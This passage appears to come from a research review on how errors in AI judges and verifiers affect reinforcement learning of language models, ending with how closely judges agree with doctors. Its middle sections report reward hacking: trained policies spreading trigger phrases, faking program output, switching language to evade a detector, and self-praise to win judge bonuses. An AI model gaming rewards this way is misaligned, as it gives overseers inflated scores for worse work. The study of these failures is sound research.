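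At an error rate of 10%, the drop in performance depended on how the errors were grouped. Qwen3 8B peaked at 90.0 with correct rewards. Its peak was 0.9 points lower when the flips hit whole groups, 0.7 lower when they hit one test across a group, 3.6 lower when they hit single answers and 4.6 lower when they hit single results. For GLM4 9B, a model from another Chinese developer, the drops were 0.5, 1.4, 3.9 and 3.0 points, in the same order. Most of these settings had only one or two training runs, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but both models did worse when the errors were scattered across single answers or single results.

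The paper has far more data on whole-group flips. For Qwen3 8B, the average of two late evaluations stayed within one point of clean training at every tested rate up to 20%. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 lower at 30%, and 8.4 lower at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the data don't rule out a moderate loss. This interval covers only variation between training runs on the same 90 test problems.

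At 50% noise, the average late in training was 35.5, compared with 48.7 before training, and results varied hugely between runs. Even then, the reward wasn't purely random, because the deduction for a missing code block was never reversed. Many early answers ran out of space before producing any code, so some of the improvement at every noise level may come from learning to finish answers.

Two smaller checks of whole-group flips gave similar results. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B started at 54.0% and peaked at 60.0% with correct rewards and 60.3% with the rewards flipped in 30% of groups. Llama 3.1 8B, which collapsed in the mathematics experiment, showed no clear decline in its peak scores on the Python problems. Each noisy setting was run only once.

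Plesner and colleagues liken the unit tests to the criteria of a rubric. A whole-group flip would then require a judge to get every criterion wrong for every answer to a prompt, which is hard to imagine. A rubric judge's errors should instead mix the two error structures that affect single tests. The judge may misread a criterion in the same way for all eight answers and also make scattered mistakes on single verdicts.

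The first kind of error is probably milder in a real judge than in the experiment. A judge that marks a criterion as met for every answer removes that criterion from the comparison, whereas the experiment reversed it. The scattered kind is more worrying. Yazdani and colleagues found that two passes of GPT-5.5 disagreed 11% of the time on the criteria that separated the answers. That rate would result if each pass departed at random from the judge's usual verdict about 6% of the time, so the purely random part of a strong judge's error may be smaller than the 10% in the experiment. Errors that the judge repeats on every pass are additional.

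### Larger losses from errors on single answers

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards answer by answer and found much larger losses than in the whole-group experiments. They used five small models and two sets of mathematics problems, the primary-school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH. The table gives the loss in percentage points compared with training on correct rewards. The false negative rate was always 10 points above the false positive rate.

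| Model and test | Clean accuracy | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 5.6 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | – | 9.2 | – | 14.7 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | – | 1.8 | – | 0.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | – | 12.8 | – | 27.4 | – |

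At the same J of 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27.4. J can't explain the difference, and neither can model size, since the largest model lost the most. Llama-3.2-3B may have lost so little because it hardly improves even with correct rewards, but the table doesn't include the models' scores before training, which we would need to check this.

Unlike the set-up of Rad and colleagues, these runs used a variant of GRPO that skips the division by σ, and their training objective included a KL penalty. The penalty would make some of the loss permanent.

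A developer who knows the two error rates can recover part of the loss. El Mansouri and colleagues subtract the false positive rate from each reward and divide by J, which corrects the average reward. This step alone has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because the algorithm already removes any shift or rescaling that applies to the whole group. They therefore also replace σ with an estimate of its error-free value.

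With the flips in the table, the correction recovered between 0.5 and 15.5 points. With real scoring models on GSM8K, where the error rates were estimated from about 1,500 examples with known answers, it added as much as 6.7 points. In two of the five settings for Llama-3.2-1B, the corrected model beat the same model trained on correct rewards by about five points. The paper suggests that the correction also prevents overfitting. The run with correct rewards may instead have scored low by chance, in which case the table understates the losses for that model.

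### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong entry in an answer key causes the same error every time the question appears, unlike a random flip. The verifier rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts only the wrong answers that match the key. The false negative rate for that question is 1, so J equals minus the false positive rate. If a quarter of the policy's wrong answers match the key, J is −0.25. J may still look good when averaged over the whole dataset, even though training pushes steadily in the wrong direction on some questions.

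*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* measured how much wrong labels harm training. Zhu and Kang started with mathematics problems that earlier researchers had labelled with a Qwen model's wrong answers. In a sample of 20 of these labels, eight were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the dataset for these reasons, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

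Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 8.5 to 10 points less accurate when trained on the cleaned-up wrong labels than when trained on correct ones. It did no better than when it was rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Making 10% of the labels wrong lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, and larger shares lowered it further. Training on random numbers as labels made the model less accurate than the untrained model.

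The last result doesn't fit the formula well. A random number almost never matches any answer, so J is close to 0 and training should only stall. It did stall for Rad and colleagues, but it collapsed here and in Lv and colleagues' experiment. When J is near 0, the average push described by the formula is too weak to counter the random movements of a real training run.

Zhu and Kang found similar damage from ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 training examples from a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang also tried a reward correction by Cai and colleagues, which resembles that of El Mansouri and colleagues. It didn't consistently improve results on database queries or mathematics, even though they gave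 it the true error rate in the mathematics runs. The correction assumes that errors are random, but the errors in these experiments depended on the question.

### Why some of the Qwen results are suspect

Several of the most encouraging figures come from Qwen models on mathematics, and these models can improve with rewards that contain little or no information about correctness. According to Zhu and Kang, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported gains of up to 24 points on MATH-500 from entirely incorrect labels. The usual explanation is that the model learned to solve such problems before reinforcement learning began, and that many kinds of reward will bring the ability out. If so, a small gap between noisy and clean training is weak evidence of tolerance for noise, because much of the gain never depended on the verdicts. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for phrases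 such as "First, I need to", without checking any answers, and it peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500. Checking the answers added only 5.6 points to that peak, and reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points. Zhu and Kang dispute the *Spurious Rewards* result because some of the "incorrect" labels were correct, but their own comparison with the box reward also suggests that part of the gain does not depend on right answers. Rad and colleagues' Python experiment is less open to this doubt, because the model gained only 0.6 points when the reward was pure noise.

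### The range that the experiments support

A loss of three points matters more if training without errors would have added eight points than if it would have added seventy. Starting scores are available for three of the experiments, so we can calculate how much of that improvement remained when random errors were added. The figures for Lv and colleagues and for Plesner and colleagues use peak scores.

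| What each error hits | J | Experiment | Share of the clean gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 0.8 | Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 98% |
| Whole group | 0.4 | Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 95% |
| Whole group | 0.2 | Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 80% |
| Whole group | 0.2 | Lv and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 95% |
| Single answer | 0.8 | Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 91% |
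| Single test result | 0.8 | Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 89% |
| Single answer | 0.7 | Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 73% |
| Single answer | 0.3 | Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 23% to 40% |

The lower rows are the better guide to judges. With scattered errors, a J of 0.7 to 0.8 (false positive and false negative rates that add up to 20 to 30%) preserved roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of the gain, though some models in the El Mansouri experiments lost more. With a J between about 0.3 and 0.7, a policy will usually still improve, but it may lose more than half of the gain within an ordinary training budget. Below 0.3, some models still learn and others fail badly.

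Another experiment by Lv and colleagues fits this range, although its errors came from real scoring models and weren't purely random. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests for help, using scorers that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. Half of the labels were good and half bad, so these accuracies correspond to a J of about 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% scorer beat the 75% scorer's policy by a net 4% of comparisons and the 65% scorer's by a net 25%. The 65% scorer also gave most answers similar scores, which may partly explain its failure.

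The range applies only if the policy already answers some of the prompts well, J is clearly positive on most individual prompts, not just on average, and no KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. All the random-flip experiments used models of at most 9 billion parameters, on tasks where a program could check the answers. They also drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the policy couldn't learn to trigger a recurring mistake.

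## Why can a judge with few errors still ruin training?

Unlike the random errors in those experiments, judges' errors are usually *systematic*, meaning that they depend on something in the prompt or the answer, such as length, format or a confident tone. A systematic error is also *exploitable* if it is a false positive and the policy can produce the feature that causes it (the *trigger*). Training then makes the trigger more common, so the judge's error rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

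### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions correctly, and the judge is perfect except that it accepts every answer containing a certain phrase. The phrase appears in 1% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, so the judge accepts 1% of the wrong answers, or 0.7% of all answers. It agrees with experts on 99.3% of answers, and its J is 0.99.

Answers with the phrase always earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.3 on average, so GRPO makes the phrase more probable. Let *f* be the share of answers with the phrase, and *a* the share of the other answers that are correct. If a single adjustable number controls *f*, the algebra behind the J law also gives the rate at which the phrase spreads:

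$$\frac{df}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{1-a}{\sigma}\,\big[f(1-f)\big]^2$$

The phrase spreads slowly at first and then quickly. If *a* stays at 0.3, the phrase takes nearly half as long to go from 1% to 2% of answers as it does to go from 1% to 50%. Once every answer contains the phrase, the judge accepts everything and J is 0. If the policy is still right 30% of the time, agreement has fallen from 99.3% to 30%. All the answers in a group now get the same score, so learning stops.

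The policy may never learn to use the phrase if it is rare enough. In a run of 100 steps with 960 answers each, a phrase that occurs once in 100,000 answers will appear about once. The policy may also learn to answer correctly before the phrase spreads. Using the phrase raises the average reward by 1 − *a*, where *a* is the policy's accuracy, so the gain shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1 as accuracy rises from 30% to 90%.

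Systematic false negatives tend to become rarer during training, but only if the policy can give right answers that the judge accepts. If a judge rejects right answers in one format, right answers in other formats get more reward, so the policy stops using the rejected format and the judge's false negative rate falls.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such errors by deliberately adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used a method closely related to GRPO for 500 steps, then tested the models on 500 new problems.

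| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
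| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused a *delay*, meaning the policy learned more slowly but ended close to the result of clean training. OLMo was an exception when half of its right answers were rejected, finishing 13.5 points lower. Even a verifier that rejected every right answer written in English only delayed training. Qwen got around this by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by padding its answers with repeated words, which made the language detector misclassify them.

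Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving well short of the clean result, which Egashira and colleagues call a *plateau*. Rewarding "Certainly" also led to a plateau, while rewarding "python" caused a *collapse* that left both models far worse than before training.

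The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. The models trained on "Certainly" put the word before ordinary working, most of which was correct. Those trained on "python" wrote a short program they couldn't run, then made up its output. For the problem above, the made-up output was −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637.

The results were consistent across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same three patterns. But part of the improvement over the starting scores comes from how the models sample. The untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3% when it chooses its words less randomly.

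### Why the starting error rate didn't predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between plateau and collapse with a quantity they call *conditional advantage*. Take all the answers that contain a trigger *t*, work out the advantage each would have had under a perfect verifier, and average them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers with the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the error-free advantage of answer *y*. Suppose half of all answers are right, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If answers with the trigger are right 60% of the time, the trigger's conditional advantage is 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. A positive value means the trigger tends to accompany good answers.

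They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase that the untrained model used in 5% to 15% of its answers. The paper gives details for four of them:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
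| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The share of answers that contain a phrase is roughly the verifier's false positive rate at the start of training. The first two phrases began with almost the same rate, but one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse in which the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. The last two also began with similar rates, and "let me verify" did hardly any harm.

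A phrase spreads partly because the judge rewards it and partly because the answers containing it are reinforced. "Add the first" is common in correct working, so reinforcing correct answers also reinforced the phrase. "Let me verify" tended to appear in wrong answers and was fairly rare, so it disappeared as the model learned to add. "Reason step by" also tended to appear in wrong answers, but it was common enough to take over before that could happen.

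All four verifiers had a J of about 0.85 or more before training, which would have preserved most of the improvement if their errors had been random. Some verifiers that made fewer errors at the start did more damage. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, fewer wrong answers qualified, but the models did worse than when near misses on both sides counted. This is probably because a one-sided error teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

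The outcome also depends on the model being trained. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. Rewarding near misses, which had only held back the other models, made this one collapse at nearly every tolerance tested.

A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When "python" was rewarded 80% of the time, training slowed badly but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models no longer exploited it. A trigger that is rewarded half the time is worth using only while honest answers succeed less often than that. This is somewhat reassuring about rubric judges, because a stylistic trick may get a judge to mark one criterion as met in some answers but not in others.

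Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was also enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

### Errors that nobody planted

Real judges have many weaknesses at once, and people who use them for training usually don't know what those weaknesses are. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately judges compare an answer with a reference answer, then used some of the judges to train Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics. Their test set has 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1.

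Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were 92.0% and 94.8% accurate (a J of 0.84 and 0.90), and training on their verdicts clearly improved the policy. The weaker judges, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, were 81.1% and 61.0% accurate (a J of 0.62 and 0.22). Gupta and Joshi report that judges at or below 81% made the policy worse than it was before training. The *VerifyBench* paper says more cautiously that weaker judges "may even degrade" the policy. No language model judge in the training runs fell between 81% and 92%, so the results don't locate a threshold.

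If the 81% judge made the policy worse, random error can't easily explain it, because policies usually improved in the random-flip experiments when J was 0.62. Yan and colleagues blame substantial bias in how the weak judges assigned rewards. Another possibility is that the judge was less accurate on the policy's own answers than on the test set, whose answers came from 22 other models.

These judges also had reference answers, which judges of open-ended answers often lack. When Yan and colleagues removed the references, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 95.8% to 78.9% for the much larger Qwen3-32B.

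Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a safer judge, either. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. A program compared its answers with a key, and a small language model rechecked the answers the program rejected. With the program alone, Qwen's average score on six tests peaked at 55.0%. Adding an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters as the second judge raised the peak to 57.3%.

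Fine-tuning then made the small model a better judge. It now accepted 62% of the right answers that the program had missed, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. For about 450 steps, training on its verdicts looked normal. Then the reward shot up, while the score from GPT-4o, the reference judge, fell steeply. Some answers with no meaningful content can get a judge's approval, and the policy had learned to produce them. Its best average score was 55.6%, hardly better than when it was trained with the program alone.

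The policy never gamed a third judge, xVerify-3B, which was even more accurate, so accuracy didn't cause the problem. xVerify-3B gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more chances to mislead the judge, but their training runs included only one judge that doesn't write out its reasoning, and it was also twice the size of the others.

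### Stronger policies make mistakes that are harder to catch

A judge's error rate can rise even if the policy never learns to fool it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right answer, its J for the stronger model would be only 0.17.

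The pattern held for nearly every judge in all three subject areas. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong answer reads like a right one. The judges remained good at recognising right answers, and did slightly better when a stronger model had written them.

This evidence about training is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues compared different models instead of following one policy as it improved. Some direct evidence comes from policies whose answers are graded against their own majority vote. In one run described by Gupta and Joshi, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. A separate judge may stay more accurate than a policy that grades itself. Still, a developer who measured a judge's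 agreement with experts before training cannot be sure that the figure still applies at the end.

Programs that check answers can also have this problem. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved problems whose answers were harder to match. These false negatives are usually less dangerous than accepting wrong answers.

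### Planted preferences in rubric judges

In the arithmetic experiments, a single word earned the full reward. A rubric judge is more likely to have a mild preference that raises an otherwise reasonable score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a preference in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against a rubric, and a second checked them for a chosen feature. If it found the feature, the answer received a bonus of 0.5.

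The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise and a particular format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice for each feature, once on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and once on health questions (HealthBench). They defined the start of exploitation as the step by which the total reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

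| Tasks | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Blessings | – | Not seen |
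| Health | Format | – | Not seen |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with success in the first 60 steps. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Within each set of tasks, the policy exploited a preference sooner when the odds ratio was higher. There were only six runs, but the order is consistent with the arithmetic results, where features of good answers spread along with those answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited two of the preferences because the behaviour they involved was too rare in those tasks.

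Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B managed only 66% of the time even when told to use it, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Of the three preferences the policy exploited, self-praise took the longest to emerge and did the most harm. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with a judge that had no planted preference. It kept a little of that improvement when the judge favoured particular words (44.4) or blessings (43.2), but fell to 36.1 when the judge favoured self-praise. On a test of instruction following, all three preferences left the policy below its starting score of 31.7, and self-praise again led to the lowest score, 23.7.

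A bonus of 0.5 is large, and real judges' preferences may be weaker. Exploitation came later with smaller bonuses, but the order of the preferences stayed the same when Wang and colleagues tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. All runs used one small policy.

A second judge may also fail to detect the problem if it shares the training judge's weaknesses. In the same experiment, the policy that had learned to praise itself on the instruction tasks scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model picks the better of two answers. The policy trained without a planted preference scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the features the policy exploited also raise scores from the model grading that test.

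### Errors that policies don't exploit

Developers have trained useful models on exploitable scorers before. The first chat assistants learned from *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that models trained this way eventually over-optimise the reward model, so their scores keep rising after their answers have stopped improving. This precedent suggests that an exploitable scorer can still be useful if training stops in time.

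Many systematic errors also never become a problem. Gupta and Joshi trained a policy with programming tests that let some faulty code through. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems was almost the same as with better tests, and the false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. Faulty code that passes a weak test may have no common feature for the policy to learn. Egashira and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded answers of a particular length. The policy rarely hit the target length, so in most runs the false positive rate stayed below 30% and training was only slower.

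These cases show that a judge's known weaknesses don't predict how training will turn out. Huang and colleagues' off-the-shelf judge accepted many deceptive answers when they tested it directly, but the policy trained on it never exploited this weakness. They suspect the policy was too weak to find it. If so, a stronger policy might. Chance also matters. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed.

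The length of training matters at least as much. If Wang and colleagues had stopped after 100 steps, they would have seen the policy exploit only two of the eight preferences. Huang and colleagues would have seen nothing wrong with their fine-tuned judge if they had stopped after 400 steps. A short run with a good judge may therefore be safe when a longer one isn't, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen if training continued.

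Gupta and Joshi conclude in their October 2026 survey that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Controlled experiments, such as those on arithmetic, support this well, but the wider evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Exploitable errors also lack a theory comparable to the J law for random errors.

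They advise measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. Repairing the judge is harder. In one study they cite, retraining a judge on the triggers that had fooled it prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge, but another search found new triggers, which the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

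## How closely do judges agree with doctors?

The best judges now agree with doctors on single rubric criteria about as closely as doctors agree with one another. This standard is lower than it sounds because two doctors who read the same answer often reach different verdicts.

### How far doctors agree with one another

The largest collection of such verdicts comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each combining a prompt, an answer and a criterion, and nearly all had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

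Physicians agreed with each other about 78% of the time. But 77% of all the verdicts were "met", so a program that marked every criterion as met would have agreed with a physician 77% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement between physicians is a kappa of only about 0.37.

The disagreement doesn't come from a few unusually harsh or lenient doctors. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%, which leaves 81.8% at the level of individual cases. Judging from the disagreement rate, roughly a quarter of that remainder reflects real differences between answers that both physicians noticed, rather than disagreement.

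Physicians disagreed most often on borderline answers. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the answer had a nearly perfect pass rate, and on 38.5% where the pass rate was below one half. Part of this gap arises because the pass rates come from the same votes, but a weaker pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas left the case itself out of the pass rate calculation. Borderline answers also matter a lot in training, which depends on differences between rollouts.

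Missing information also made disagreement more common. When a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that current knowledge doesn't settle the question, the rate was about the same, at 13.4%. Perhaps doctors find it easy to agree that an answer should admit what medicine doesn't know. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

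Doctors have reached higher kappas in other studies. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports kappas of 0.56 to 0.66 between doctors on whether answers were correct, with raw agreement of 80% to 89%. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* and found a kappa of 0.51 between doctors. Their raw agreement was 76%, slightly lower than in the original HealthBench data, but the kappa was higher because only about half of the criteria were met.

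### What physician-level agreement meant for GPT-4.1

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the HealthBench judge. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its macro-F1 against physicians was 0.709, while macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the conversation's theme. OpenAI concluded that the judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

Macro-F1 can't be converted into error rates, but Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, published the underlying counts for one important criterion, whether an answer is factually accurate. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians marked each of 5,105 cases.

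| | Both clinicians: accurate | Clinicians disagree | Both clinicians: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1: inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

After correcting for chance, GPT-4.1 agreed with a clinician about as much as the two clinicians agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.24 and 0.26 respectively. GPT-4.1's raw agreement with a clinician was higher, at 79% compared with 75% between the clinicians, but a program that called every answer accurate would also have reached 79%.

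GPT-4.1 was also much more likely to accept an inaccurate answer than to reject an accurate one. Among the cases on which the clinicians agreed, it accepted 55% of the answers they called inaccurate and rejected 6.5% of those they called accurate, which gives a J of 0.39. A policy trained on these verdicts would get full credit for more than half of the answers in which both clinicians found a factual error.

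Walter and Irwig's method for three raters accounts for cases where two clinicians agree but are both wrong. If GPT-4.1 and the two clinicians err independently, and the clinicians are equally reliable, the counts give a J of about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.60 for a clinician. GPT-4.1 would then accept 47% of inaccurate answers and a clinician 27%.

Kaul and Khurshid show how much estimates of accuracy depend on such assumptions. Even if every unanimous verdict is right, GPT-4.1 could be anywhere from 66% to 100% accurate on these cases, depending on who was right when the verdict wasn't unanimous.

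### The range across published studies

GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and factual accuracy is a broad criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 and found higher figures.

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
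| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

Many of these tasks were narrower than grading a reply to a patient. The highest raw agreement came from multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, and the highest kappa from rating the quality of medical images. Researchers also tend to publish agreement figures to justify a judge they have already chosen, so poor judges are probably underrepresented. In one of the studies, raw agreement of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others.

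The choice of reference can affect measured agreement more than the choice of judge. In another study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy because either answer to a yes-or-no item will do so when the experts are split. If experts split on half of the items, a coin toss would match at least one of them 75% of the time.

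Small changes to the material can also sharply reduce agreement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. A developer who tested it only on the original concepts would have missed this drop.

### How well the newest judges do

Hisada and colleagues tested models from the second half of 2026. For one answer to each of 77 consultations, two physicians marked whether the answer met each criterion, and a group that included physicians then settled their disagreements. This produced 997 reference verdicts, of which 48% were "met". The table shows five of the nine judge configurations.

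| Judge | Kappa with the settled verdicts | Correlation of whole-answer scores | Average error in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without written reasoning | 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without written reasoning | 0.65 | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.59 | 0.63 | −0.22 |

A small open model agreed with doctors as closely as the much more expensive ones did. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its reasoning first, its kappa fell to about 0.65.

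All nine configurations had a higher kappa than the 0.51 between physicians. But the judges were compared with a settled verdict and the physicians with each other's individual verdicts, so the kappas aren't directly comparable. If physicians err independently and equally often, a kappa of 0.51 implies each has a J of about 0.72. The best judges, with a J of about 0.70, would then be roughly as good as one physician.

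A smaller check by Hisada and colleagues on the original English cases supports the same conclusion. The judges reached a macro-F1 of about 0.67 against individual physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.73 between the physicians.

Every judge also gave the answers lower scores than the physicians did, by 0.05 to 0.22 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. Scoring answers too low is usually less dangerous in training than giving them undeserved credit.

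Other judges have been too lenient, especially when a question leaves out something important. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a clinician each judged whether 50 responses were appropriate. GPT-5.5 accepted 17 responses that the clinician rejected, and the kappa between them was 0.26. Accepting a response only if all four judges in the study approved it raised kappa to 0.56 and roughly halved lenient errors. A second clinician agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.47. With so few responses, these figures are rough, and the 95% interval around 0.56 is 0.27 to 0.79.

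Judges also agree with doctors much more closely on some kinds of mistake than on others. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with a physician on 500 medical responses. Kappa was 0.76 for errors stated with confidence and 0.75 for invented entities, but 0.44 for misread clinical clues and 0.42 for misapplied terms. Identifying the last two probably requires more medical interpretation.

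The same model can agree closely with physicians on one set of cases and poorly on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), a Claude model agreed with physicians on 91% of scores for emergency-room cases, while physicians agreed with each other on 88%. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, while a Gemini model reached 68%. No judge matched the physicians on all five sets of cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar comparison by Williams and colleagues, in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion.

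### Why rankings can differ when verdicts agree

Judges did much worse in a study that asked for overall preferences. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, collected 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. In a blinded test, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and the physicians rated them on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs without a rubric.

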